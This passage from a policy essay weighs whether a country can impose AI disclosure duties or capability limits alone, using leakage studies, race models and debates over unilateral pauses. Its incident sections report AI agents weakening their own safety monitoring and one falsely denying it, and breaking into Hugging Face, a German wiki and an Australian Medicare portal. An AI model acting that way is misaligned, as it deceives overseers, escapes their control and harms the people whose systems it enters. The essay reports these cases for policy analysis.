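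These are some of the clearest measurements of rules sending business abroad, and the effects are fairly small. For a company with $10 billion of assets in America and $2 billion elsewhere, a 5.3% increase in foreign assets is $106 million, or about 1% of its American assets. Neither percentage is a leakage rate, which also depends on how much the Act reduced business at home. If the Act had cut the company's American assets by $500 million, the leakage rate would be 21%. If it had cut them by $200 million, the rate would be 53%. The companies in the data were probably better able to move than most because they already had foreign operations. But they could also escape the strictest rules by building in a cleaner American county, which was presumably easier than building in Mexico, whereas a national cap on AI training would apply everywhere in the country.

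The IPCC reported in 2007 that, in most models, the emission cuts rich countries had promised under the Kyoto Protocol would cause leakage of 5% to 20%. Europe began charging power stations and heavy industry for carbon in 2005, which let researchers check for actual leakage. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and co-authors, used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported for each region from 2007 to 2014. European carbon pricing covered 261 of them. Leakage should have been especially likely to show up in such companies because they could shift production between factories they already owned. The study found no evidence of it, even among companies that used a lot of energy. Naegele and Zaklan also found none in trade in manufactured goods.

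These results are consistent with the models. The European price was below €15 a tonne for much of that period, and the government gave many of the permits away to the industries most likely to leave, so companies had a far weaker reason to move than they usually do in the models. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023, well outside the range the study covers. The models also include leakage through the fuel market. A study that follows emissions inside companies can't isolate that effect, because fuel becomes cheaper both for companies that Europe regulates and for those it doesn't.

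Still, predictions that companies will leave to avoid a modest cost have a poor record. The carbon evidence is therefore encouraging for disclosure duties, which impose a modest cost on AI developers. It is less useful for judging caps, because a steel company facing a carbon price of €15 can pay it and make as much steel as before, whereas a developer under a compute cap can't buy the right to train a bigger model unless the government sells permits.

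### Severity or mobility?

Here are the five cases, roughly from the mildest rule to the harshest.

| Rule | How mobile was the activity? | How concentrated were the suppliers? | What did the rule follow? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Hard to leave until 2007, easy after | Hundreds of foreign companies | Sales of shares to American investors | No clear loss of listings by 2005 |
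| European carbon price | Low | Thousands of plants | Territory | No leakage found, 2007 to 2014 |
| Clean Air Act | Low for old plants, higher for new investment | Many manufacturers | Territory | Foreign assets up 5.3%, foreign output up 9% |
| Stem cell funding limit | Moderate, through foreign co-authors | A few specialist laboratories at first | Federal money | Output 59% behind, then a recovery by 2007 |
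| Bitcoin mining ban | Very high | Many miners, some of them tiny | Territory | World total recovered in six months |

The disclosure rule moved very little activity, the rules that raised costs moved little or none, and the ban moved a great deal. This pattern fits the claim that leakage rises with severity, but five cases can't establish much, and the harshest rule also applied to the most mobile activity. If China had banned steelmaking, the world's steel output might have taken many years to recover.

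Two of the cases come closer to a controlled comparison, and they show that severity and mobility both matter. Mobility was about the same across the countries doing stem cell research, but severity varied, and the countries with tighter restrictions lost much more of the field. The burden of Sarbanes-Oxley was much the same in 2007 as in 2006, but leaving became easier, and departures jumped.

The size of the effect seems to depend more on how easily an activity can move than on how severe the rule is. Pollution rules forced companies to spend substantial sums for decades, yet the increases Hanna found abroad were below 10%, probably because a factory is expensive to abandon. Bitcoin machines fit in a shipping container and run anywhere with cheap electricity. A very severe rule would mostly stop an activity that can't move, while even a fairly mild rule might cause a move that costs almost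 nothing, such as changing the official home of a volunteer software project.

The effect of market concentration is harder to judge, but concentration probably makes leakage less likely and more damaging when it happens. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* surveyed 49 mining companies that together had 48% of the world's hashrate, or about 1% each on average. In an industry this dispersed, many small miners could hide from the Chinese police and many foreign ones could expand. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, all well known, so hiding is much harder. But if one of them moved its training abroad, it would take a large part of the world's frontier work with it.

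The five cases offer the weakest evidence on how rules that apply where a company sells differ from rules that apply where it is based. Sarbanes-Oxley was the only disclosure rule among them and also the only rule tied to a market, so there is no way to tell which feature kept foreign companies in New York. A disclosure duty that a developer could escape by relocating might be worse at keeping companies than Sarbanes-Oxley was.

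Frontier training is harder to move than cryptocurrency mining but easier to move than a factory, because a developer can rent data centres abroad. How easily it can rent them depends partly on governments, since most of the best chips are American designs that need US government permission to go to many countries. The SEC kept foreign companies in the New York market until 2007 by making it hard to leave. Export controls could similarly make it hard for American developers under a cap to move their training abroad, but they wouldn't hold back a Chinese developer that already had its chips.

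## The case that one country can adopt disclosure duties alone

A disclosure duty doesn't need export controls to keep developers in place, because they have so little reason to leave. The argument that one country can adopt such a duty without waiting for others has four premises:

1. The duty costs little compared with what a frontier developer spends.
2. It doesn't delay research.
3. A developer can't escape it by leaving the country, provided that it applies to whoever sells there.
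4. The information is useful even if no other country acts.

The claim about cost is the safest, since even a hundred compliance staff would cost a developer with $30 billion in revenue only 0.1% of it. The claim about delay is probably true too, because researchers can keep working while lawyers write the disclosures, though nobody has measured this. Abiri thinks governments worry too much about lost time, and uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that they must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On whether companies would leave, Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might quit the EU if its rules were too strict, but OpenAI still sells there. A company could escape disclosure duties by building and using a model only abroad and never selling it, but that would be much more trouble than filing a report.

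A disclosure duty does little harm because it is cheap to comply with, causes no delay and is hard to escape. But a duty to publish useless information would have the same features, so the case for one country adopting a disclosure duty alone depends mostly on whether the information is useful.

### What reports have revealed

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gave outsiders an argument to check. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it.

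Six months later, METR had evidence that something like this was happening. Its November assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for that explanation.

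Mowshowitz notes that the finding surprised METR's team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A government that expects AI research to go 20% faster should plan differently from one that expects it to go twice as fast, whatever China discloses. The case for a legal duty is that Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and another company might not.

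### What incident notices have revealed

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Any other company that lets agents work on its systems can now check for the same problem.

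Other countries use this information too. On July 24, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, published advice for businesses and government on the risks of AI agents. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting requirements Britain had for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Foreigners therefore get some of the benefit of American disclosure without contributing to it, but this doesn't reduce the benefit to Americans.

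No frontier AI law seems to have required OpenAI to publish any of these cases, so it could choose what to leave out. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents also took over a German wiki, and the events closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face hack. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. An official who had received reports of both incidents could have asked what they had in common.

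A disclosure duty on developers would also miss some incidents that happen at other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that one agent created fake online identities. The institute isn't a developer, so a law like SB 53 wouldn't have required it to report anything.

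### The Medicare breach and a legal deadline

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

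OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the company emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

Suppose Australia had required notice within 72 hours of the company discovering an incident.

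| Stage | What happened | With a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | 54 days |
| Internal record to first notice | 29 days | 3 days |
| First notice to prime minister's office | 9 days | 9 days |
| Total | 92 days | 66 days |

The deadline would have saved 26 days. It might have saved more, because OpenAI could have documented the breach before August 12. California's 15-day limit would have saved 14 days. A law that also named a staffed office to receive the notice could have cut most of the nine-day delay inside the government.

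A 26-day delay matters when anyone else could exploit the same vulnerability in the portal. The harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. But three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), and their owners would presumably have wanted to know in August.

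No deadline of this kind would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI apparently didn't know. In the Hugging Face hack, too, OpenAI noticed its agent's days-long attack only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. A deadline that starts at discovery may even delay detection further, because a company that searches its logs less thoroughly has less to report. A duty to review the logs of any agent with internet access, say once a week, would have done more for Australia than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

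The American state laws as written would probably have changed nothing. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 wouldn't have required a report, and its notices go to California's government, not Australia's. But Australia can write its own law making prompt notice a condition of selling AI to Australians, and it has no frontier developers to lose. Information Age reports that the breach has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

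### Does disclosure help rivals?

Publishing can help a rival by revealing methods, which the rival copies, or by revealing how far ahead a company is, which may change how recklessly the rival competes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies the second effect with a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone. Teams also have a level of enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

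Suppose two bitter enemies know that one of them is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would, because it has nothing to lose. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.2, where its rival could overtake only by taking no precautions at all. The leader wins and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Had it been ahead by 1 or more, it could have been perfectly safe. In general:

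leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the average risk when nobody knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everything. For two teams, these give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
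| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when companies know nobody's capability, including their own, but a law can't stop a company from knowing how good its own models are. The relevant change is therefore from each company knowing only its own capability to each knowing everyone's. When the companies are bitter enemies and the range of capabilities (µ) is 2, that change raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With less enmity and a smaller range, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a leader that can see it is well ahead stops cutting corners. The paper is therefore not always evidence against openness, although people cite it that way.

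The model also assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning that depends on the lead, now measured after subtracting safety, and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.5, a team wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 10. When m is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners gains a team too little to justify the risk, and the race is safe whatever the teams know. At middling values of m, private information is the most dangerous. Public information becomes the most dangerous only when small leads are nearly always enough to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that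 Germany would fail to build one.

It is hard to know where frontier AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which seems to describe training a bigger language model. But in a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that the top labs published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what the older model predicts. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

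*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that a ruinous race may be unavoidable when companies doubt whether their rivals are rational, which is a reason to let them see each other's safety plans. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a reason not to tell a company that it is losing. However, the experiment used a short, stylised race, and its main findings came from exploratory analysis rather than analysis planned in advance.

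These results apply to only part of what disclosure laws require. Rivals already know roughly how good each other's released models are, because they can buy and test them. SB 53 mostly adds information about risks, safeguards and accidents, and a competitor that reads about an accident mainly learns how to avoid one. The theory is most worrying when it comes to disclosing information about unreleased models and the speed of internal research, which is what METR examined.

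### METR's redactions and confidential reporting

For its November assessment, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and saw its data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute use, as well as test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to reveal where redactions affected its findings, though it found some redactions hard even to describe. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge how long the acceleration might last.

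The redactions probably helped America's relative position but made METR's work harder for everyone to check. In a letter of December 4 titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the full report to a House of Commons committee, while accepting that this makes verification hard (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but asking for the report in confidence by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

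Byrne's distinction is the best reply to the worry about rivals. A company can publish its conclusions and give the evidence to officials who keep it secret. The public then learns, for example, that research has doubled in speed, the government can check the claim, and a Chinese developer learns little that it can use. The same arrangement suits incident notices, since publicly describing the flaw in the Medicare portal before it was fixed would have helped hackers.

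Confidential reporting has its own drawbacks. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so officials would need staff who could interpret it. Each additional copy also increases the risk of theft. If 20 governments each held the evidence and each had a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). It would be safer for a developer's home government to hold the details and share its conclusions with allies, although British MPs might reasonably object to relying on US conclusions without seeing the evidence.

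The American government could ask for the evidence now. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legal duty to disclose would be better than a subpoena because it would cover every large developer. If only Anthropic has to hand over its evidence, the company that was most open with METR will be treated worst, and other developers will learn not to invite METR in.

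### Cheap because they change nothing?

A harder problem is that disclosure duties may cause little leakage because they change little. CSIS found that the state bills that became law mostly copied industry practice. If a law requires only what companies already do, it adds no costs and gives them no reason to leave, but the public learns nothing new from it. On this view, the duties cost little only because they aren't useful, which contradicts the argument's premise that they are. SB 53 didn't cover even the Hugging Face hack, which offers some support for this view.

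But a law that requires existing good practice still matters when a company would like to stop following it. OpenAI published 19 cases but did not disclose the German wiki incident. A disclosure duty covering every unauthorised break-in by an agent would have required OpenAI to report that incident too.

The duties could also become much more useful without becoming expensive. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report all 19 cases promptly and each report took one employee a full week. That is 760 hours of work, or $114,000 at $150 an hour. Nobody would move a data centre to save that much. Widening the definition of an incident and naming an official to receive the notice would also cost little, though searching billions of agent runs every week would cost more. The state laws are weak mostly because of how legislators defined an incident and whom they told companies to notify, and legislators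 can change both.

The objection is right that disclosure duties don't by themselves restrain companies. A company can truthfully report that its research has doubled in speed and then double it again. In the letter, White calls METR's findings "serious" and mentions voluntary steps that Anthropic is taking in response to the pace of progress, but competitors don't have to copy those steps. Disclosure might prompt a company, its customers or Congress to act, but it doesn't force any of them to.

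### A path to heavier rules

Opponents of regulation have a good reason to fear even a harmless reporting duty. Reports will sometimes contain alarming news, and alarmed voters may demand a cap on capability. A country that adopted disclosure because it was safe to adopt alone could then end up with a cap, which is unsafe unless other countries adopt one too. The Illinois audit duty is already some evidence of escalation.

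In the earlier example, a cap that blocked one new model would cost the developer with $30 billion in revenue about $6 billion in the first year. If a disclosure law raised the chance of such a cap by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $300 million, ten times the cost of the compliance staff.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is five points, zero or negative. Alarming news comes out even without reporting duties, as when Reuters found out about the German wiki, and a government that learns of a danger from the press has little other information. Reports can also be reassuring, as when METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk. If better information reduced the chance of a panicked, badly designed cap by five points, the gain by the same arithmetic would be $300 million.

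Supporters of heavier rules make the same prediction and welcome the outcome. A government can't enforce a limit on the speed of AI research if it can't measure that speed. According to White's letter, Amodei wants the law to include a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement", and checking compliance would require something like METR's access. These supporters see reporting duties partly as a way to build up the inspectors, records and legal powers that a limit would need.

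Whether that is good or bad depends on the merits of the later limit. But Congress would have to vote on the limit separately, and it could require reports for years without ever passing one. A developer that would accept reporting but not a limit can also wait until Congress is debating one before looking at sites in Norway.

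## The case that capability limits need other countries

If Congress does debate a cap, opponents will bring up China first. President Trump already has. On September 13, 2026, a day after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Trump replied that the United States must keep its lead over China and that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Spelled out, the argument against limiting capability alone has four steps:

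1. A limit slows developers at home.
2. Foreign developers don't slow down.
3. The harm arises wherever someone builds the system, or losing the lead is itself a grave harm.
4. A country that acts alone therefore pays for the limit without becoming safer.

People who aren't much afraid of AI rely on the second half of step 3. An article in Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who said in May 2025 that America would beat China by innovating faster and shouldn't "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, warned that if America falls behind China in AI it will fall behind everywhere. The article also quotes industry lobbyists who used the race with China to argue against state AI laws in general. But the argument doesn't apply to all such laws. A state reporting duty hardly slows anyone, so step 1 doesn't hold for it.

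People who fear AI tend to use the first half of the argument. In June 2026 Anthropic called on developers to set up a way to slow down or pause if AI starts improving itself faster than society can manage, but warned that a unilateral slowdown could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). Anthropic also believes the second half. It writes in its post about 2028 that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen its army.

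Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the second half of this case to three ideas that became popular in Washington: that human-level AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently. If it arrives gradually instead, being a few months behind might be little more than a commercial nuisance.

### Who slows down, and by how much

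Step 1 is true of any limit that works. Some limits, like Anthropic's six-week delay, barely slow anyone, but they reduce the lead by almost nothing and add little safety, so they are hardly counterexamples.

People disagree more about what a slowdown would achieve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are much better subjects, and Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts the ability to hold back capability as one of three "security factors", alongside progress in safety research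 and the ability to measure risk. On that view, a limit helps mainly if researchers make progress on the other two while it lasts.

Step 2 is too absolute. Chinese developers who copy American models would slow down somewhat, though probably by much less than a month for each month of American delay. Beijing might also choose to slow down. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) treats this as a more interesting question than whether Washington will listen to the AI employees who signed July's open letter. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and aren't aiming for human-level AI. If so, they have less reason to exploit an American pause than Washington assumes. But Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack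 and defence, and a private Chinese lab can aim for more advanced AI than its government does.

A mutual pause avoids step 2. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander writes a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that both countries pause and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter would rather discuss the real difficulties, such as China refusing to pause, or agreeing and then secretly cheating.

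### Sunstein and the Clean Air Act

In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues against step 3 using the example of the Clean Air Act. Hardly anyone thinks the United States should have waited for China before passing it. Smoke from an American power station makes Americans ill whatever China does, so a law against it is worth having if its benefits at home exceed its costs at home. American courts also hear fraud, libel and trespass cases without waiting for China, and AI companies can already face such cases. Sunstein would support a new AI commission that goes somewhat beyond those laws, for example to protect property and computer security.

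Climate change is a harder case because China's emissions warm America too. Sunstein still thinks acting alone is probably right. Cutting greenhouse gases also cuts other pollutants that kill people nearby, and it spares Americans some of the harm from warming even if no other country acts.

In a comment on the essay, Matt Reardon objects that AI doesn't work by small steps like this. Reardon argues that past some level of capability the winner may take everything, and that the same work carries a small chance that everyone loses everything. Reardon accepts that some AI rules are worth having whatever rivals do, but sees the current debate as being about rules strong enough to make people feel very secure against extinction, which directly affect who wins.

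Which of them is right depends on why a catastrophe would happen. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have a 10% chance of causing one. If the risks are independent, such as the risk that a careless team fails to contain a model, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% (1 − 0.9²). An American limit that removed the whole American risk would cut that to 10%, much as cleaning up one power station reduces total pollution. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that nobody knows how to control such a system, so that whoever builds it first causes the catastrophe. The risk is then 10% with or without the American limit. The limit could change only the date of the catastrophe and the nationality of the developer, unless someone used the extra time to solve the control problem.

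Sunstein's essay is subtitled "Yes, the US Can Regulate Unilaterally", but he also concedes that the commission should not stifle desirable innovation or endanger US interests. Someone who thinks that losing the lead would endanger those interests could accept his whole argument and still reject a compute cap. The argument works better for liability, security rules and disclosure duties. It also supports some limits on what companies do in their own labs. If a rule had stopped OpenAI from running agents it couldn't contain, Hugging Face would have been safer regardless of what anyone in China was training.

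### How bad is second place?

The other half of step 3 concerns who wins the race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start should probably run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race if they can. Likewise, the closer the United States and China are in AI, the more reason each has to fear losing and the more sense a truce makes.

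That supports cooperation between equals, but it partly supports racing for a country that is well ahead. Goldstein and Salib accept that each increase in a lead might be worth more than the last, which would give the leader more reason to race the further ahead it gets. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington by matching one of OpenAI's reasoning models. A seven-month lead falls somewhere between being level and being well ahead, and nobody knows how long the race will last.

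Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacks the reasoning itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He summarises the reasoning roughly as the claim that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Alexander once praised "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, but racing works equally well for anyone who believes they are right. A Chinese official could follow the same four steps with the countries' names swapped and conclude that China mustn't slow down alone.

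This doesn't refute step 3, since each country could be right that the other's victory would be bad for it. But if both governments accept the argument, both keep racing, even if they would prefer a mutual limit.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Step 4 assumes that a country acting alone at first will stay alone. The country could instead pause, see whether others follow, and resume if they don't. Several writers debated this in late 2026, though they were mostly discussing companies.

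Alexander's post *Against SURA* criticises "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that people, companies and countries should stop building dangerous AI whatever their rivals do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the case against this view. On that argument, a global pause ("Plan A") would be best but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes depends on "Plan C", the plan for a world without one. Stopping alone would improve the chance of Plan A but give up Plan C. In Buterin's description of Plan C, the companies that take safety most seriously widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, use the lead to make it safe, and release it just before the others catch up.

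Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that there is a better way to stop alone. A leading company would announce that it had stopped capability research, move the staff to safety work and products instead of firing them, and start training again if others didn't pause in response. It could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It could later strengthen the definition with other companies and governments. The company would lose some months but keep its staff and existing products.

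A company that pauses first would find it hard to decide when nobody is following. Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if others do. Irving objects that a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals to keep such a promise, which companies seldom do, so the promise might be no easier to get than the pause. But under Irving's plan, a company would have to make a similar judgement before it resumed training, and a rival that announced a pause while it kept experimenting could leave the company guessing for months.

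Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He still expects reasonable versions of stopping unilaterally to help even under Plan C, though he admits the effect could be positive or negative. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) objects on more practical grounds to saving the lead for the end, because Anthropic probably won't have even a month of lead left, which is little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years.

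Alexander answered Buterin mostly with analogies about politics and war: war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender, and no country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the reply and offers different analogies. In one, a country secretly races to build enough nuclear weapons to seize power by threatening human extinction. Another country races to make the same threat first, so that it can seize power itself and then disempower its rival. Pace thinks a government that discovered both plans should punish both countries.

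The two analogies differ in how far the weapon threatens its owner. A missile in a silo is mainly a danger to the enemy, so a country that gives it up unilaterally makes a real sacrifice. An AI that its developers can't contain is a danger to them from the day they switch it on. Alexander's comparison therefore suits someone who mostly fears Chinese dominance, and Pace's suits someone more worried about losing control.

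Some of this applies to countries, which Alexander's definition of SURA explicitly includes. Congress could attach the same condition to a law, such as a three-month pause that lapses unless the president certifies that China has begun to slow down. But Congress can't define a pause around one company's teams, as Irving suggests a company could, because the law has to cover every developer. Congress also reverses its decisions much more slowly than a chief executive, so it would need to write the expiry date into the law. One advantage Congress has is that no American rival can replace the companies it stops.

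Lifland's plan to pause and negotiate with China already makes a country's pause conditional. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the US government tried to slow China by other means.

### A rule for acting alone

These disagreements can be put into a single comparison. Acting alone reduces harm if:

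risk removed at home > risk added abroad + cost of the lost lead

Risk added abroad comes from work that moves to less careful developers, or from rivals that hurry when they see a chance to win. The cost of the lost lead can be split further:

cost of the lost lead = increase in the chance that China overtakes × harm if it does

The table gives risk in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe. It gives the harm of China overtaking the United States as a fraction of a catastrophe, so that everything is in one unit. The numbers are made up. The dove and the hawk are considering the same American limit.

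| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed at home | 4 points | 3 points |
| Risk added abroad | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Increase in the chance that China overtakes | 10 points | 15 points |
| Harm if it does, compared with a catastrophe | 10% | 50% |
| Cost of the lost lead | 1 point | 7.5 points |
| Effect of acting alone | 2.5 points less harm | 5.5 points more harm |

The hawk and the dove disagree on all four assumptions, but only their disagreement about how bad it would be for China to overtake decides whether the limit reduces harm. If the dove adopts the hawk's figure for risk removed at home, the limit still reduces harm, by 1.5 points. With the hawk's figure for risk abroad, or for the chance that China overtakes, it reduces harm by 2 points. But if the dove accepts that China overtaking would be half as bad as a catastrophe, the limit increases harm by 1.5 points. Likewise,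 the hawk's answer changes only if the hawk accepts the dove's view that it would be 10% as bad, and then the limit reduces harm by half a point.

With the dove's other numbers, the limit is worth adopting alone if China overtaking would be less than 35% as bad as a catastrophe. With the hawk's other numbers, that threshold is about 13%.

With other made-up numbers, a different assumption could decide the result. Someone who thinks nobody will use the extra time well should put the risk removed at home near zero, and then the limit fails whatever they think of China. Still, people probably disagree more about the harm of a Chinese lead than about anything else in the table, partly because it depends on what they fear about AI. Those who most fear losing control of AI have the least reason to worry about coming second, because it hardly matters who builds a system nobody can control, so the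 right figure in that case is close to zero. But 50% might be too low if the builder can control the system completely and uses it to rule everyone else.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues for erring on the side of restraint because the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and a society that stopped for too long would very likely start again. This is a good answer to someone who worries about delayed medicines, but a weaker one to someone who worries about falling behind rival countries, because a country that restarts its research may not be able to regain its lead.

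### Spending part of a lead

Limits vary in length, and the first months of delay cost much less than the later ones. Suppose the American lead is equally likely to be any length between four and ten months. A rule that costs the United States four months of lead then leaves it in front for certain. Beyond that:

chance that China overtakes = (months of lead lost − 4) ÷ 6

Losing five months of lead gives China a 17% chance of overtaking, and losing eight gives it 67%. (The dove's 10 points and the hawk's 15 correspond to losing a little under five months.) In the earlier comparison of rules, a six-month limit shortened the lead by four months and a twelve-month limit shortened it by eight. Under these assumptions, a six-month limit carries no chance of losing the lead, but extending it to twelve months creates a large one. Even the dove would put the harm from the twelve-month limit at 6.7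 points, more than the 4 points of risk that the limit in the table removes.

Real estimates have no sharp cutoff at four months, so a careful government would start with a shorter slowdown. Pacing and caps on research compute suit this better than a full pause, because officials can tighten them gradually and loosen them if China gets too close. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that a slowdown of about a month wouldn't put the American lead at risk, so the first phase needs coordination only among American companies. In a reply, another LessWrong user checks this against Epoch AI's index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on October 23, scores 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to beat that score, on April 23, six months earlier.

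The best reason for a country to save its lead is that a month used now won't be available later, when models are more dangerous and a pause might be more useful. Plan C depends on this argument. But a government that waits may not recognise the critical moment, and a theft could wipe out the lead in the meantime. Research on today's models can also begin immediately. A country might reasonably use one or two months early and keep the rest.

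But a few months of delay won't achieve what most supporters of slowing down want. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two and writes that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead. If China loses only a third as much time as the United States does, a one-year delay shrinks that lead by eight months and a two-year delay by sixteen. Amodei's hope therefore depends on the rest of the plan, in which Washington keeps its export controls and seeks an agreement with China. Lifland wants a delay of many years, which would be even harder for one country to achieve alone, and concludes that it probably requires international coordination.

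### Would restraint bring China to the table?

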